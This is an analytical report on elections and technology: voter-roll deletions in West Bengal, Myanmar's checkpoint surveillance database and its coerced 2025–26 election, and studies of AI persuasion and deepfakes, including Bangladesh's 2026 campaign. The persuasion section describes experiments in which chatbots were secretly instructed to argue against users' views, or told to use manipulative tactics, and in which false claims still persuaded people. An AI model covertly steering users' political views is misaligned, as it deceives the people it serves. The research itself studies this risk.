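*s* = (1 − *h*₁)(*r* − *w*) + *h*₁.

The seat changes hands if

*p* × *s* × deletions > the winner's margin.

Rajarhat New Town, a constituency near Kolkata, is the most extreme case. The BJP won it by 316 votes after judges had removed 24,132 people from the voter roll. At 92% turnout, those people would have cast about 22,200 votes. The runner-up would have needed a lead among them of about 1.4 percentage points (316 ÷ 22,200). In a two-party race, 50.8% of their votes would have been enough. In Ashoknagar, where the BJP won by 9,408 votes and judges removed 10,483 people, the runner-up would have needed a lead of nearly 98 points at the same turnout.

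Counting only adjudicated deletions, Ray estimates that 26 of the BJP's 207 wins would have reversed if all the deleted voters had backed the runner-up. The party would still have won 181 seats, well above the 148 it needed for a majority. Ray also estimates that 11 seats would have changed hands if 60% of the deleted voters had backed the runner-up, but this assumes the other 40% would not have voted. If they had voted for the BJP, the runner-up's lead among the deleted voters would have been 20 points, and only four seats would have changed hands.

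Adding the other contestable deletions makes a larger difference. If all 6.0 million people had voted for the runner-up, the BJP would have lost 69 of the seats it won, leaving it with 138, ten short of a majority. The table shows the results under less extreme assumptions, with turnout at the local rate. The middle column applies Ray's formula to a seat where the runner-up won 41% of the vote, the average across those 69 seats.

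| Partisanship setting | Deleted people who vote for the runner-up | BJP seats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 207 |
| 0.3 | 59% | 199 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 182 |
| 0.7 | 82% | 162 |
| 0.95 | 97% | 148 |
| 1 | 100% | 142 |

The BJP would have lost its majority only if the deleted people had voted almost unanimously against it and had turned out at the same record rate as their neighbours. If their turnout had been even a tenth lower, the BJP would have kept its majority however they voted. Lower turnout seems likely, because some of the people officials recorded as absent or relocated had presumably moved.

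### Rival estimates

Other researchers made different assumptions but mostly reached similar conclusions. Dey estimated the result with all 9.08 million deleted names restored to the roll. If the deleted voters had all backed the runner-up and the new voters had all backed the winner, the BJP would have won about 117 seats. If the deleted voters had split as their constituencies did in 2021, it would have won 166. Both estimates probably exaggerate the effect, because they include votes from the 2.4 million people recorded as dead.

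In Scroll, the political scientists Bhanu Joshi and Neelanjan Sircar reported that each percentage-point reduction in a constituency's roll was associated with a 0.38-point shift in the margin towards the BJP. They found no comparable pattern in Bihar, where the BJP's alliance was already in power. After removing this association from the results, they estimated that the BJP would have won about 163 seats, with an 89% chance of a majority.

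But the association may have other causes. Cities lost many names because people there move often, and city voters may have turned against the TMC for unrelated reasons. The model also leaves out statewide effects. If the revision made the BJP look stronger everywhere, or demoralised TMC supporters, the TMC could have lost votes even where few names were deleted. Joshi and Sircar calculated that a further statewide shift of two points towards the TMC would have brought the BJP's chance of a majority below 50%.

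The political scientist Gilles Verniers is more sceptical. In The Caravan's *Control All, Delete* (2026), he calls attempts to count the BJP's excess seats "at best, incomplete and, at worst, meaningless". Nobody can know how people who didn't vote would have voted, which is a good reason to distrust precise seat totals. But even under the most extreme assumption about adjudicated voters, the BJP would have a comfortable majority, unless the revision also changed how other people voted.

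So the deletions probably did not decide who governs West Bengal. They may well have decided some seats, although Ray goes too far in saying that particular results "did indeed turn on" them. In Bhabanipur, for example, Mamata Banerjee, the TMC chief minister, lost by 15,105 votes after about 36,500 contestable deletions. At 92% turnout, she would have needed a lead of about 45 points among the deleted voters to win, which is possible but far from certain.

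For the discrepancy software, 26 seats is the more relevant maximum, since officials recorded people as absent or moved by other means.

### Deletions in seats the BJP already held

Ray also compared all 294 constituencies for signs of partisan targeting. Seats the BJP had held since 2021 had about 15 more adjudicated deletions per 1,000 voters than other seats, after adjusting for how close the 2021 result was, distance from Bangladesh and whether the seat was reserved for a disadvantaged caste or tribe. That is roughly 3,500 to 4,000 extra deletions in an average constituency, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

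The same seats had about nine fewer deletions of absent and relocated people per 1,000 voters. Their total rate of contestable deletions was not clearly different from that of other seats. Ray considers the pattern in adjudicated deletions consistent with strategic targeting, but describes the analysis as correlational and does not try to establish a cause.

This caution is justified because the comparison doesn't include the Muslim share of each constituency, even though adjudicated deletions rose with that share. It also doesn't explain how a local BJP politician could have influenced software that the Commission controlled, or judges whom the Supreme Court had brought in. Party workers might have filed more objections in these seats, but there is no way to confirm this from the data.

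Targeting in these seats would also explain little of the BJP's victory, since the party already held them and took another 130 from the TMC. When Ray applied the most extreme settings only to seats the BJP had held in 2021, the party still had 200 seats.

### Weak oversight despite active courts and a free press

West Bengal had much more oversight than Xinjiang. The TMC, which ran the state government, opposed the revision in court. Journalists obtained internal records, and the Sabar Institute extracted data from official documents that nobody could search electronically. The Supreme Court supervised the process, brought in judges who restored 3.25 million people, and created tribunals that have since reversed many deletions.

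Yet West Bengal counts as weakly governed for this one process, because hardly anyone judges had removed could get a correction before polling day. Courts and journalists usually need months to uncover and correct a mistake, but the Commission left only weeks between the deletions and the vote. It was also allowed to use rules that no outsider had tested. Good institutions can fail in this way wherever officials can make mass decisions much faster than anyone can review them.

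It is harder to judge how much concentrated control contributed. The Commission chose the matching rules and changed them as it went along. According to The Reporters' Collective, the Commission turned the officials legally responsible for the rolls into "rubber stamps" or powerless intermediaries. Booth-level officers, who knew the families, could have settled many spelling mismatches in seconds. An outside auditor who tested a few hundred names in November would probably have noticed that the software did not match "Md" with "Mohammed". Either check could have spared many people a summons.

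But independent judges, not the Commission, made the final decision on the 2.72 million people removed after adjudication. They might have removed many of the same people even if the Commission had used better software, because some had no documents and others may have been ineligible. Concentrated control therefore explains who had to prove their eligibility better than it explains who failed to do so. To measure its effect on the deletions, researchers would need the tribunals' decisions on people the software flagged only because of a spelling, and the Commission has not published those decisions.

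## How is AI surveillance used around elections that are not free?

In an election that is not free, the rulers ban or jail their serious opponents before anyone votes. This makes outcomes like those in West Bengal unlikely, where an opposition party won the election and judges restored millions of names to the voter roll. The rulers usually still want a quiet campaign and a respectable turnout, and surveillance can help them get both without tampering with the count.

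Police who can trace phones or recognise faces may find the people organising an election boycott before it starts. Identity checks on roads and in hotels can stop organisers from reaching other towns. Surveillance can also influence ordinary voters. People who support the boycott may vote anyway if they expect officials to notice their absence, and people who doubt that the ballot is secret may choose the ruling party to be safe. These effects depend on what voters believe, so even a system that works badly could produce them.

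Myanmar's military government held an election that was not free in three phases, on 28 December 2025 and on 11 and 25 January 2026. The army had seized power in February 2021, three months after the National League for Democracy (NLD) won an election by a landslide, and has been fighting armed resistance groups ever since. *From Sham to Scam* (2026), a briefing by FIDH, an international federation of human rights groups, reports that the army-backed Union Solidarity and Development Party (USDP) won 231 of the 263 elected seats in the lower house.

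### Checkpoints and databases

The Person Scrutinization and Monitoring System (PSMS) lets police and soldiers look up travellers in a national database. The government began building the database in 2022 by copying paper records, which it said covered 52 million citizens, according to Frontier Myanmar's *Electronic oppression* (2025). It then began scanning the fingerprints, faces and irises of people over ten. The records mark people the authorities want to arrest. Officials were using them at passport offices and airports by 2023, and in March 2025 police began checking bus passengers on highways.

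A former medical student described one of these checks to Frontier Myanmar. She had quit to join the Civil Disobedience Movement, the largely peaceful protest movement that followed the coup. In May 2025, her bus stopped near the city of Mawlamyine, where a policeman was typing details from ID cards into a tablet. Checking everyone would have taken too long, so he picked young people from areas with strong resistance forces, such as Rakhine and Magway. She got through. The policeman, not software, decided whom to suspect. Most people in Rakhine belong to ethnic minorities, so home region also served as a proxy for ethnicity.

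A match in the database doesn't always lead to arrest. BNI's *Junta Uses PSMS System to Track and Arrest Opponents* describes a civil servant in the same movement who tried to cross the border at Tachileik. An immigration officer scanned his card, showed him the words "Black List" on the screen and told him he couldn't leave the country.

The government also collects data on hotel guests, air passengers, SIM cards and people liable for conscription. Progressive Voice's *Digital Tyranny* (2025) describes a plan to combine all of this in the national database. Officials could then find an organiser who avoided every checkpoint but had once registered at a hotel. But in Fulcrum's *Myanmar's Digital Authoritarianism*, the political scientist Su Mon Thazin Aung cites a local security industry insider who said the system was not yet fully integrated. The authorities still relied heavily on informants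 and on watchlists compiled by hand. They aimed their digital surveillance mainly at about 50,000 people with links to the opposition.

Officials expanded the checks as the election approached. Mon News' *Mon State sees tighter enforcement of PSMS surveillance system* (2025) reports that in October 2025 officials added PSMS scanners at bridges and town gates in Mon State, in the south-east, citing election security. One young man there said he now went out only when necessary. Myanmar Internet Project's *Digital Oppression Issues from November 2025 to January 2026* records that in December officials in Yangon, the largest city, began using the system to check overnight guests.

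### What the 1,657 arrests show

The best-known figure about the system is the military's claim, reported by the campaign group Human Rights Myanmar, that PSMS flagged 1,657 "fugitives" between 7 March and 21 May 2025 and that police arrested them. That is about 22 people a day.

The group treats this number as the total for the whole system, but it probably covers only one region. Frontier Myanmar attributes the same number and dates to police in Mandalay Region, and BNI cites a Mandalay police statement about roughly 1,650 arrests. The national total may therefore be much higher, though nobody outside the government seems to know it.

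Those arrested included alleged deserters from the army and police, and people the police called common criminals. The figure doesn't show how many were political opponents. It also leaves out how many travellers the police checked and how many they arrested by mistake, so outsiders can't work out how often travellers were wrongly flagged.

The database probably contains mistakes. An immigration officer told Frontier Myanmar that staff copying the old paper forms "often had to guess what was written". Errors can get the wrong person arrested or protect someone the authorities want. Frontier Myanmar reported that a teacher who had joined the protest movement paid a broker 70,000 kyat (about $16) to look up his status, and found that the database didn't mention his involvement. The military didn't fully control the data, since people with money and contacts could use such brokers to find out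 what the police would see.

The database probably led to more arrests. Before police had it, they usually just glanced at faces and ID cards at checkpoints, and they could hardly have compared every name with a long paper list. Police in Shan State stopped a university student who didn't know that her record listed an accusation of financing terrorism three years earlier. But all 1,657 arrests took place at least seven months before the first phase of voting, so they are better evidence that the army was hunting deserters and resistance supporters than that the database affected the election.

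### Does the system use AI?

Human Rights Myanmar told the UN in a submission that PSMS combines AI, digital ID cards and face recognition, and can identify someone from a picture alone. Mizzima's *Myanmar junta deploys AI-powered Russian and Chinese tracking system* (2026) reports a resistance group's claim that the system pairs face recognition from Huawei with a Russian application.

Frontier Myanmar could not confirm who had supplied the system. Its sources said officials were in practice only checking personal details by hand against the digitised database. Looking up an ID number this way does not require AI.

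Some of those who made the stronger claim have since become more careful. Human Rights Myanmar wrote in a later paper, *The effect of digital repression on transitional justice in Myanmar*, that the military's surveillance tools used "perhaps facial recognition". The Myanmar Internet Project, which monitors digital repression, had also said that PSMS used AI. After the election, its *Digital Repression During the Three Phases of the Sham Election* mentioned only a report that the authorities might connect the system to face recognition.

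Both accounts could be true of different places or dates. Frontier Myanmar published its article in June 2025, and the authorities upgraded the system that autumn. *Five Years After Coup, Myanmar’s Digital Authoritarianism Enters New Phase*, by two analysts at the digital rights group Access Now (Wai Phyo Mint and Bamrungchok, 2026), mentions reports of iris scans at roadside checkpoints, which would need some form of automated matching. However, the travellers who described their own experience saw officials type a number or scan a card. There is good evidence for a searchable watchlist and much weaker evidence for face recognition within PSMS.

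The case that the authorities use AI in their city cameras is stronger. According to Fulcrum, Reuters found that Myanmar's "Safe City" network, which the elected government began and the army expanded, used face recognition equipment from Huawei and two other Chinese companies. Su Mon Thazin Aung adds that the authorities have arrested protesters after matching their faces to camera footage. In December 2025, according to Myanmar Internet Project, strike committees said police were increasingly using camera footage, phone interception and SIM tracking to find strike leaders. It's unclear whether software or police officers identified the strike leaders in the footage.

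If checkpoints regularly catch people travelling with somebody else's ID card, the system probably compares faces, because a simple ID lookup would let them through. A defector with a copy of the software could confirm which method it uses, much as the leaked police app revealed how part of Xinjiang's system worked.

### Voting machines and the secrecy of the ballot

A month before Myanmar's election, James Rodehaver, who leads the UN human rights office's Myanmar team, warned that the new electronic voting machines did not let voters leave a ballot blank or spoil it, and might let the authorities track who had voted and for whom, according to Reuters' *UN warns on voter surveillance ahead of Myanmar election*. UN News (2025) reports a warning that introducing the machines alongside AI surveillance and biometric tracking could further damage trust in the vote.

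The machines did make every voter pick a candidate, which was the first concern. Anyone officials forced to go to a polling station therefore could not protest by spoiling the ballot, as voters normally can. This requires no AI or surveillance. The second concern was that the machines might link votes to names, and there is no good evidence that they did.

Voters had little reason to feel reassured about the voting machines. Myanmar Digital News, a state outlet, quoted a visiting Russian observer who had heard from officials that the machines were fully protected against "external" electronic interference, but voters who feared the government were worried about interference from inside. A man who voted in Mawlamyine told Mon News (2026) that neither the public nor the candidates knew how to check the count or were allowed to. One candidate complained that a machine in Kawhmu, near Yangon,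 had registered the same major party six times in 12 presses. No independent expert could open the machine to find out whether this was a fault or fraud.

Most of the documented pressure on voters was much simpler. Human Rights Myanmar describes armed soldiers at polling stations, local authorities who demanded to see marked voter lists, and factory workers who had to return with ink on their thumbs to prove they had voted. According to FIDH, troops and police in two townships in Bago Region also controlled which party people voted for by going door to door and telling one person in each house to tick the USDP on paper ballots for the whole household.

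The UN human rights office found similar coercion. UNOG's *Myanmar military controlled ballot exacerbates violence and social division* (2026), a summary of the office's briefing, says more than 100 villagers in Sagaing Region spent a night in detention and had to cast advance ballots. Others voted because they feared conscription or trouble renewing a passport. Linked databases could make such threats easier to carry out, but a ward official could also carry them out with a paper list.

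It is hard to tell how much surveillance raised turnout. By the official count, 13.1 million of the 24.2 million eligible voters in participating townships voted, or about 54%. Wai Phyo Mint and Bamrungchok think fear of the consequences of staying away was probably part of the reason people voted. The surveillance system was supposed to make people vote, but about 11 million did not. Some of them had moved, had no interest in voting or feared armed groups that had warned them not to vote, so FIDH oversimplifies by treating them all as boycotters.

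The monitors at Myanmar Internet Project likewise reported widespread fear that PSMS would lead to arrests over the election, but recorded no specific case. They also saw no major rise in arrests that used technology on the three voting days. The system may have discouraged people without any arrests, or people may have been more afraid of the soldiers at the door. Comparing turnout in similar townships with and without PSMS checks might help distinguish these explanations. But the election commission's website was offline almost continuously from December to March, and it now blocks visitors from abroad.

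### How much the older methods did

The government had largely decided the result before it expanded the checkpoints. A 2023 law made every party register again with an army-appointed election commission. The NLD and dozens of others refused, and the commission dissolved them. *Old Generals, New Clothes* (2026), by the Asian election-monitoring network ANFREL and the independent expert group SAC-M, calculates that the parties still registered had won only 9.8% of the seats in 2020. To compete nationwide, a party also needed 50,000 members, offices in 110 townships and a deposit of 100 million kyat (about $50,000), and only six parties qualified.

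The other methods affected very different numbers of people:

| Method | Recorded scale | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Party registration law | Removed parties that had won about 90% of seats in 2020 | None needed |
| Areas without voting | 67 of 330 townships and about 4,000 wards and village tracts elsewhere | None needed |
| Election protection law | Action against 404 people | None documented |
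| Air attacks | 408 reported attacks, with 170 civilian deaths verified | None documented |
| Communications shutdowns | About 131 townships offline in September 2025 | None needed |
| PSMS | 1,657 arrests in spring 2025, but none recorded over the election itself | Disputed |

FIDH cites an estimate that 10.5 million eligible voters, about 30% of the national total, lived in the areas without voting. Many of these areas were outside the army's control, so the war was part of the reason they were left out.

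The election protection law is the method most closely connected to surveillance. It allowed prison sentences of up to 49 years for putting up anti-election posters. The government set up teams to monitor online discussion around the clock, and Myanmar Internet Project counted at least 38 people the authorities had detained under the law for what they did online, about 9% of the 404. Police did not always need software to find such people, because the army's supporters also reported posts to them, and at least one case began with such a complaint.

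Air attacks killed and frightened far more people than checkpoints could, but it is less clear that the election caused them. Fighting continued throughout the election period. FIDH counted 308 airstrikes in the six weeks around the voting, up from 220 in the same weeks a year earlier, but civilian deaths from all armed clashes and attacks fell from 351 to 281.

Shutdowns can hinder digital surveillance. When the army cuts off a township's phones, people there can't easily organise or report an attack, but the police also lose access to residents' calls, locations and posts. The army seems to have accepted this loss where it was fighting and relied on monitoring in the cities it held. Some resistance forces also restricted communications by confiscating satellite internet equipment.

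Without PSMS, the NLD would still have been off the ballot and the USDP would almost certainly have won. The system more likely affected individuals, such as organisers who could not travel. Concentrated control made that harm worse, because nobody outside the military's command could correct the watchlist. An independent court with power over the list might have spared the student in Shan State, but it would not have changed the result unless it could also overturn the ban on parties.

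### What outsiders can't see

The lack of recorded election arrests through PSMS is only weak evidence that there were none, because those detained may never learn whether a database, an informant or a neighbour led to their arrest. Travellers can see the tablet at a checkpoint but cannot tell why a name is on the watchlist or what the software does with a photograph. Human Rights Myanmar says its knowledge of the military's surveillance comes from leaked documents, partner organisations and whistleblowers.

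The army and activists also both have reasons to make the system sound powerful. The army benefits if people think it can find anyone, while activists want to warn people at risk and persuade foreign governments to impose sanctions. The activists may well be right to urge caution, but exaggerated warnings can keep people at home as effectively as a real checkpoint.

Evidence is scarcest where the army's violence is worst. *Myanmar's Manufactured Election*, by Internet in Myanmar, says the townships that were offline "produced no OONI measurements and cast no ballots" (OONI measures internet censorship). The Indian Panorama reports that the UN thought the true number of deaths from air attacks was probably higher than 170, given the blackouts and witnesses' fear. Some evidence no longer exists. ANFREL and SAC-M report that in February 2026 officials ordered election staff to burn voter lists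 and ballot papers from 2020. Investigators could have used those records to test the fraud claim with which the army justified the coup.

Unequal access to records also distorts comparisons between countries. Researchers could trace West Bengal's voter-roll deletions by constituency and cause, and Amsterdam published the tests that showed its welfare software was biased. The main figure for Myanmar's PSMS is one the police chose to release. A count of documented failures would therefore make India and the Netherlands look worse than Myanmar, mostly because people in those two countries can obtain records and publish them safely.

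Secrecy hides real abuses in closed countries, but believing every allegation to make up for that would be a mistake, because secrecy also makes false technical claims hard to disprove. The 1,657 arrests are best treated as the minimum number of people police have caught with the system, and its use of face recognition remains unconfirmed.

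## Can AI persuasion and fake media swing an election where independent media are weak?

Myanmar's generals banned their strongest opponent, so they had little need to persuade voters. Where opposition parties can still win, parties and foreign governments have more to gain from changing what voters believe. They can use AI to do this in three ways, which people often group together as "disinformation".

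A chatbot can persuade a voter by answering objections and arguing for one side, which might change whom the person votes for or convince them that voting is pointless. Fabricated media, such as deepfakes, supply false evidence. A fake recording of a candidate taking a bribe could lose that candidate votes, and a fake announcement that the candidate has withdrawn could keep supporters at home. Fake social media accounts that flood a debate can make an opinion look more popular than it is or bury other people's posts. Voters may then back the apparent winner, or not bother to vote because the result seems settled.

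Weak independent media could make all of these more effective, because fewer journalists check what people hear and fewer voters see corrections. But most of the good experiments come from rich democracies, where voters have plenty of other sources.

### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested leading AI models against people with a proven talent for persuasion. In three of their four experiments, English-speaking participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with either a person or an AI, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

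| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours on paid preparation. Later, 43 of them returned after eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

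AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Holding AI to human length and speed cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12 and eliminated its lead over the coached debaters. Across the experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of the claims were false. This is worrying for places with few journalists, because voters there can't count on somebody else to catch the errors.

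The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A chat with AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour, including signing petitions. Neither study measured whether anyone voted.

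Most of the effect on opinions faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later and found that AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. A campaign would therefore do best to reach people shortly before they vote.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

These participants had agreed to a conversation and received payment for it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people mostly choose what to discuss. They built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned each person to one of three groups for the next eight weeks:

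- In the "stealth" group, the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation.
- The control group used the chatbot without this instruction.
- The "overt" group also used the ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

The researchers then treated one survey question, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were a ballot proposal. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved support by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), while one overt conversation moved it by 21 points. A more sensitive three-question measure showed a stealth effect, but it was only about a tenth as large as the overt one.

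The chatbot rarely had a chance to raise basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers, worried by the slow start, had added economic news and suggested topics to the service. Basic income was also a favourable choice because it fits into any conversation about jobs or money, whereas abortion came up in only 0.04% of conversations.

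Lack of opportunity doesn't explain everything, because even among people who received the arguments, the estimated effect was less than a fifth of the effect of overt persuasion. This is probably because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained argument. The stealth group also rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that wanted a large effect would have to argue more openly, which would make it easier to catch. That seems right for a company that only changes a chatbot's instructions, as they did in their experiment. A company could also retrain the model to be more persuasive, or push it towards one party on every topic, and they tested neither. However, they chose an issue on which few Americans have firm opinions, and would expect smaller effects in a high-profile election.

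### Do the results apply to poorer countries?

AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes an experiment by David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues on the 2024 US presidential race. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs*, after about six minutes with a chatbot that promoted the opposing candidate, Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Kamala Harris, and Harris supporters moved more than two points towards Donald Trump. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, reports that about a third of the effect remained after a month. Because the same method gave such different results in three fairly rich countries, there is little basis for predicting its effect in Nigeria.

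*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the largest comparison that includes a poorer country. It reports studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked with a Gemini model that pushed one side of a question about policy, money or health, while others read cards that favoured one side. On policy questions, the chatbot changed more minds than the cards did, and telling it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, made no clear difference to its success.

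Indian participants differed from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy, they were more likely to sign a petition or donate, although fewer of them strengthened their original view. But these comparisons used the overall rate in each country, not how much the chatbot added to the effect of the cards, so they show that Indians behaved differently in the study, not that AI influenced them more or less. The participants were also online workers, who are hardly typical of Indian voters.

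Trials in Africa and Latin America are only beginning. *AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information* (2026), the registration of a trial in Benin, reports almost no causal evidence on the political effects of chatbots and none from a low-income country. The trial covers about 3,000 university students around the presidential election of April 2026. One group is encouraged to use a chatbot on WhatsApp, a second is also given a fact-checking chatbot, and a third gets neither. The researchers will measure turnout and choice of candidate, but the trial runs until June 2027. In Brazil, the University of Virginia's *Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (2026) planned for people who distrusted the electoral authorities to have short WhatsApp conversations with an AI around the October 2026 election. Both projects examine whether chatbots inform or reassure people, not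 whether a party could use them to win votes.

AI may lack the information about local politics that it needs to argue well. In April 2025, AfricTivistes tested five chatbots on Senegal's November 2024 parliamentary election, and none could take account of recent political developments (*Bots Do Lie*, 2025). Those models are now old, and gaps in a model's local information may not protect voters much anyway, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims also persuade people.

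These effects would probably run in the same direction where independent media are weak, because people everywhere respond to arguments and information, but their size is much harder to guess. Voters with no independent newspaper may hear nothing that contradicts the chatbot, which would make it more persuasive. But some voters depend on a local patron for work or protection, and they may vote as the patron wishes whatever a chatbot argues.

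### What happened in Bangladesh

Bangladesh held a parliamentary election on 12 February 2026, its first since an uprising removed Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina in 2024. The main contenders were the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP) and the Islamist party Jamaat-e-Islami. Self-censorship remained deeply entrenched in the media, according to the EU Election Observation Mission's *Bangladesh 2026 Final Report* (2026). But the election commission worked independently, and the election was the first genuinely competitive one since 2008. The case therefore shows what fake media can do where journalism is weak but votes decide the result.

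Most of the false material didn't need AI. *2026 election misinformation trends*, by Raso, combines the work of nine fact-checking organisations that debunked 528 false claims about the election between 11 December and 20 February. AI had produced or altered about 12% of them. More than half of the 528 were graphics that imitated a news outlet's headline cards, which anyone with basic editing software can make. Fact-checkers at FactWatch had a similar result in a sample of 94 cases. According to the Dhaka Tribune, 16% involved AI, 31% were invented claims, and 24% presented old or unrelated material as new.

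False claims were most frequent in the 48 hours before polling, when the law forbids campaigning and fact-checkers have the least time to respond. Fact-checkers recorded 95 false claims in those two days, a daily rate about four times that of the campaign. Many were about cancelled voting, seized ballot papers or candidates who had supposedly withdrawn. Only 11 of the AI cases fell in this period, probably because a short rumour in a ready-made graphic is quicker to produce than a convincing video.

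Such counts miss a lot of AI material because fact-checkers look for false claims. Islam and Abrar, in *Unlabeled AI-generated media floods election campaigns as platforms fail to enforce rules*, monitored 21 Facebook pages and linked accounts that regularly posted AI-made videos, and found more than 800 in the first 15 days of January. Many showed invented people explaining their vote, such as an old man in a market who supported the BNP or a Hindu woman who said Hindus would vote for Jamaat. A fact-checker may find nothing to disprove in such a video, but hundreds of them can give a false impression of who supports whom, which is also the purpose of creating large numbers of fake accounts.

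On Facebook, 60% of the videos had no AI label, and none of the 50 TikTok videos had one. Some commenters thanked the invented people for their support, so at least a few viewers seem to have thought they were real. Islam and Abrar also suggest that the videos influenced voters, but the comments can't show that, because people who praise a video for their own party probably already supported that party.

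Chatham House's *Bangladesh election reveals a transformed political landscape* (2026) also describes signs of conventional flooding, with widespread use of comments and emojis from bots. Malay Mail (2026) reports an American research group's finding that more than 170,000 X accounts abroad posted over 700,000 claims of a "Hindu genocide" in Bangladesh between August 2024 and January 2026. The group's head called this coordinated Indian disinformation. The average of about four posts per account could reflect a large network of false accounts or many real people repeating what they had read. The count doesn't show how many of the posts involved AI.

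### Did the fakes change the result?

AI persuasion and fake media almost certainly didn't decide who governs Bangladesh. Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh's 2026 election* (2026) reviewed 72 cases of AI manipulation, 47 of which targeted the BNP, which won by a landslide. Global Voices also claims that a fake photograph of a student leader having tea with an alleged gunman had a major influence on the election, but offers no evidence of its effect on votes. The BNP might have won by even more without the fakes, but its opponents' efforts clearly fell far short of defeating it.

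A few thousand votes can decide a single constituency. Raso cites an analysis that found 22 constituencies with margins below 5,000 votes, where 2,500 people changing sides could have reversed the result. The two main alliances won almost equal numbers of these seats, so the close results don't suggest that one side gained much from fake media. On polling day, AI-made videos showed two independent candidates withdrawing and asking people to vote for a rival. Comparing these candidates' results in villages with good and poor mobile coverage might show whether the videos reduced their vote.

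The EU observers identified 23 pieces of viral disinformation that each reached at least a million views within 24 hours, and found that social media companies were slow to respond. The observers still judged the election credible and the result widely accepted. The commission, the interim government and independent fact-checkers all published corrections, so Bangladesh had more defences against disinformation than the state of its newspapers would suggest. The observers were more worried about violence. Manipulated online stories had often set off fear of mob attacks during the campaign.

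Bangladesh fits the pattern George and Klaus reported for 2024, when AI seemed to influence the year's many elections less than people had feared. Canada's 2025 election was similar. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) found that most deepfakes came from little-known accounts and reached small audiences. Highly realistic ones were rare but attracted more engagement than most political images. A single convincing fake in the last two days of a campaign may therefore matter more than many obvious ones, and an average over the whole campaign would not show its effect.

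### Real recordings that politicians call fake

The existence of deepfakes can also help politicians escape blame for things they really said, an effect researchers call the "liar's dividend". In 2023, someone leaked a recording in which the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol and others discussed the country's 2018 revolution and its leaders. Ardol said AI had produced it, but investigations found it was authentic. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, examined 105 of the most-liked replies to Ardol's statement on X and found that only two (1.9%) accepted his claim.

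An actual fake was slightly more convincing. Of 106 replies to an AI-made recording of Sudan's army chief supposedly planning attacks on civilians, 9.4% expressed belief in the story. Most of the others rejected it, usually because the writers supported the army or distrusted the person who had posted it. Only about a tenth of the reasons they gave had to do with AI.

Popular replies on X are a poor sample of the public, and Sudan was at war rather than preparing to vote. Still, the results suggest that people judge a recording largely by which side it helps. If so, the excuse that a recording is fake would work best for a popular politician whose supporters want to believe it, and would be unlikely to persuade Ardol's critics. It may also work better where no trusted journalist or laboratory can authenticate the recording.

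### Who is online, and who passes it on

An online fake can't directly reach people who are offline. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, that 36% of people in its Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. The 36% includes children, so the share of voters online is probably higher, but many voters are still offline. Radio was still the most widely used source of news in the 38 African countries surveyed by the polling organisation Afrobarometer in 2024 and 2025.

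A rough calculation shows how much this matters:

Change in support = share of voters reached × change among those reached

Suppose 36% of voters are online and one in ten of them has an openly persuasive conversation with AI. If each conversation worked as well as the overt ones in the American experiment, support would shift by 0.36 × 0.10 × 21, or about 0.8 percentage points, which would matter only in a close race. The estimate is generous because it assumes that no rival replies and that an effect measured within minutes on an unfamiliar policy would carry over to a real vote.

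One in ten may be far too high an estimate. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for the last week of September 2026, a few weeks before the US midterm elections. About 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, were about elections or voting, and users asked whom to vote for in 0.01%.

However, people who are online can pass a story on to those who aren't. Schroeder and colleagues point out that Africa's internet users include many of its journalists, officials, politicians, teachers and religious leaders. If a radio presenter repeats a false story, listeners hear it from a familiar voice and don't see the odd-looking account or distorted image that might have made them suspicious. They may also never see a correction posted on Facebook.

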